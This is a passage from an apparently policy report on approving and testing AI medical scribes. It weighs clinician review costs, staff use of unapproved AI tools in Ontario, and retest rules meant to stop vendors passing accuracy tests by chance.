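That is more than the 17 hours a clinician needs to check 100 of a scribe's notes, and the buyer has to check them only once for all its doctors. The potential savings are therefore a strong reason to avoid slow tests, but they do little to justify skipping testing altogether.

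A second worry is that staff who cannot get an approved tool will use an unapproved one. The 2024 leak of patient information from an Ontario hospital shows that the danger is real. NHS England also warns that some clinicians may use scribes without their organisation's knowledge. Its April 2025 rule immediately made long-established products non-compliant, but York does not report how many clinicians stopped using them or switched to something worse.

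The best figures come from Ontario's civil service, where Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only approved generative AI website. Between April and August 2025, it accounted for 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites, and unapproved sites accounted for the rest. Staff visited 400 AI websites in all, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe.

These figures support both sides. Staff ignored approvals, possibly because they preferred other products to the only approved one, which would be a reason to approve several. But they had an approved tool throughout, so approving one does not by itself keep people from using others. The government had not blocked the unsafe sites, and only 3% of staff had completed its training on responsible use. Doctors choosing a scribe may also behave differently from civil servants choosing a chatbot.

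The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) calls AI scribes' inaccuracies a "manageable risk" given procurement discipline and human review, so its case for adopting scribes quickly depends on gates that work. Canada's national programme used live demonstrations and was popular, which suggests that such gates need not deter users. The Royal College of Physicians makes the plausible but still unproven argument that weak oversight could slow adoption in the long run, because a serious failure would damage confidence and lead to tighter rules.

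Buyers can reduce the delay by accepting applications all year, as England has done since February 2026. A supplier that fails in March can then fix its product and reapply in May, instead of waiting years for the next tender.

Allowing retests lets a vendor resubmit a bad product until it passes by chance. An AI scribe with a 12% chance of passing an accuracy test has nearly a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The buyer should therefore require a real change to the product before each retest, use new recordings, and add up the errors from every test of the same version.
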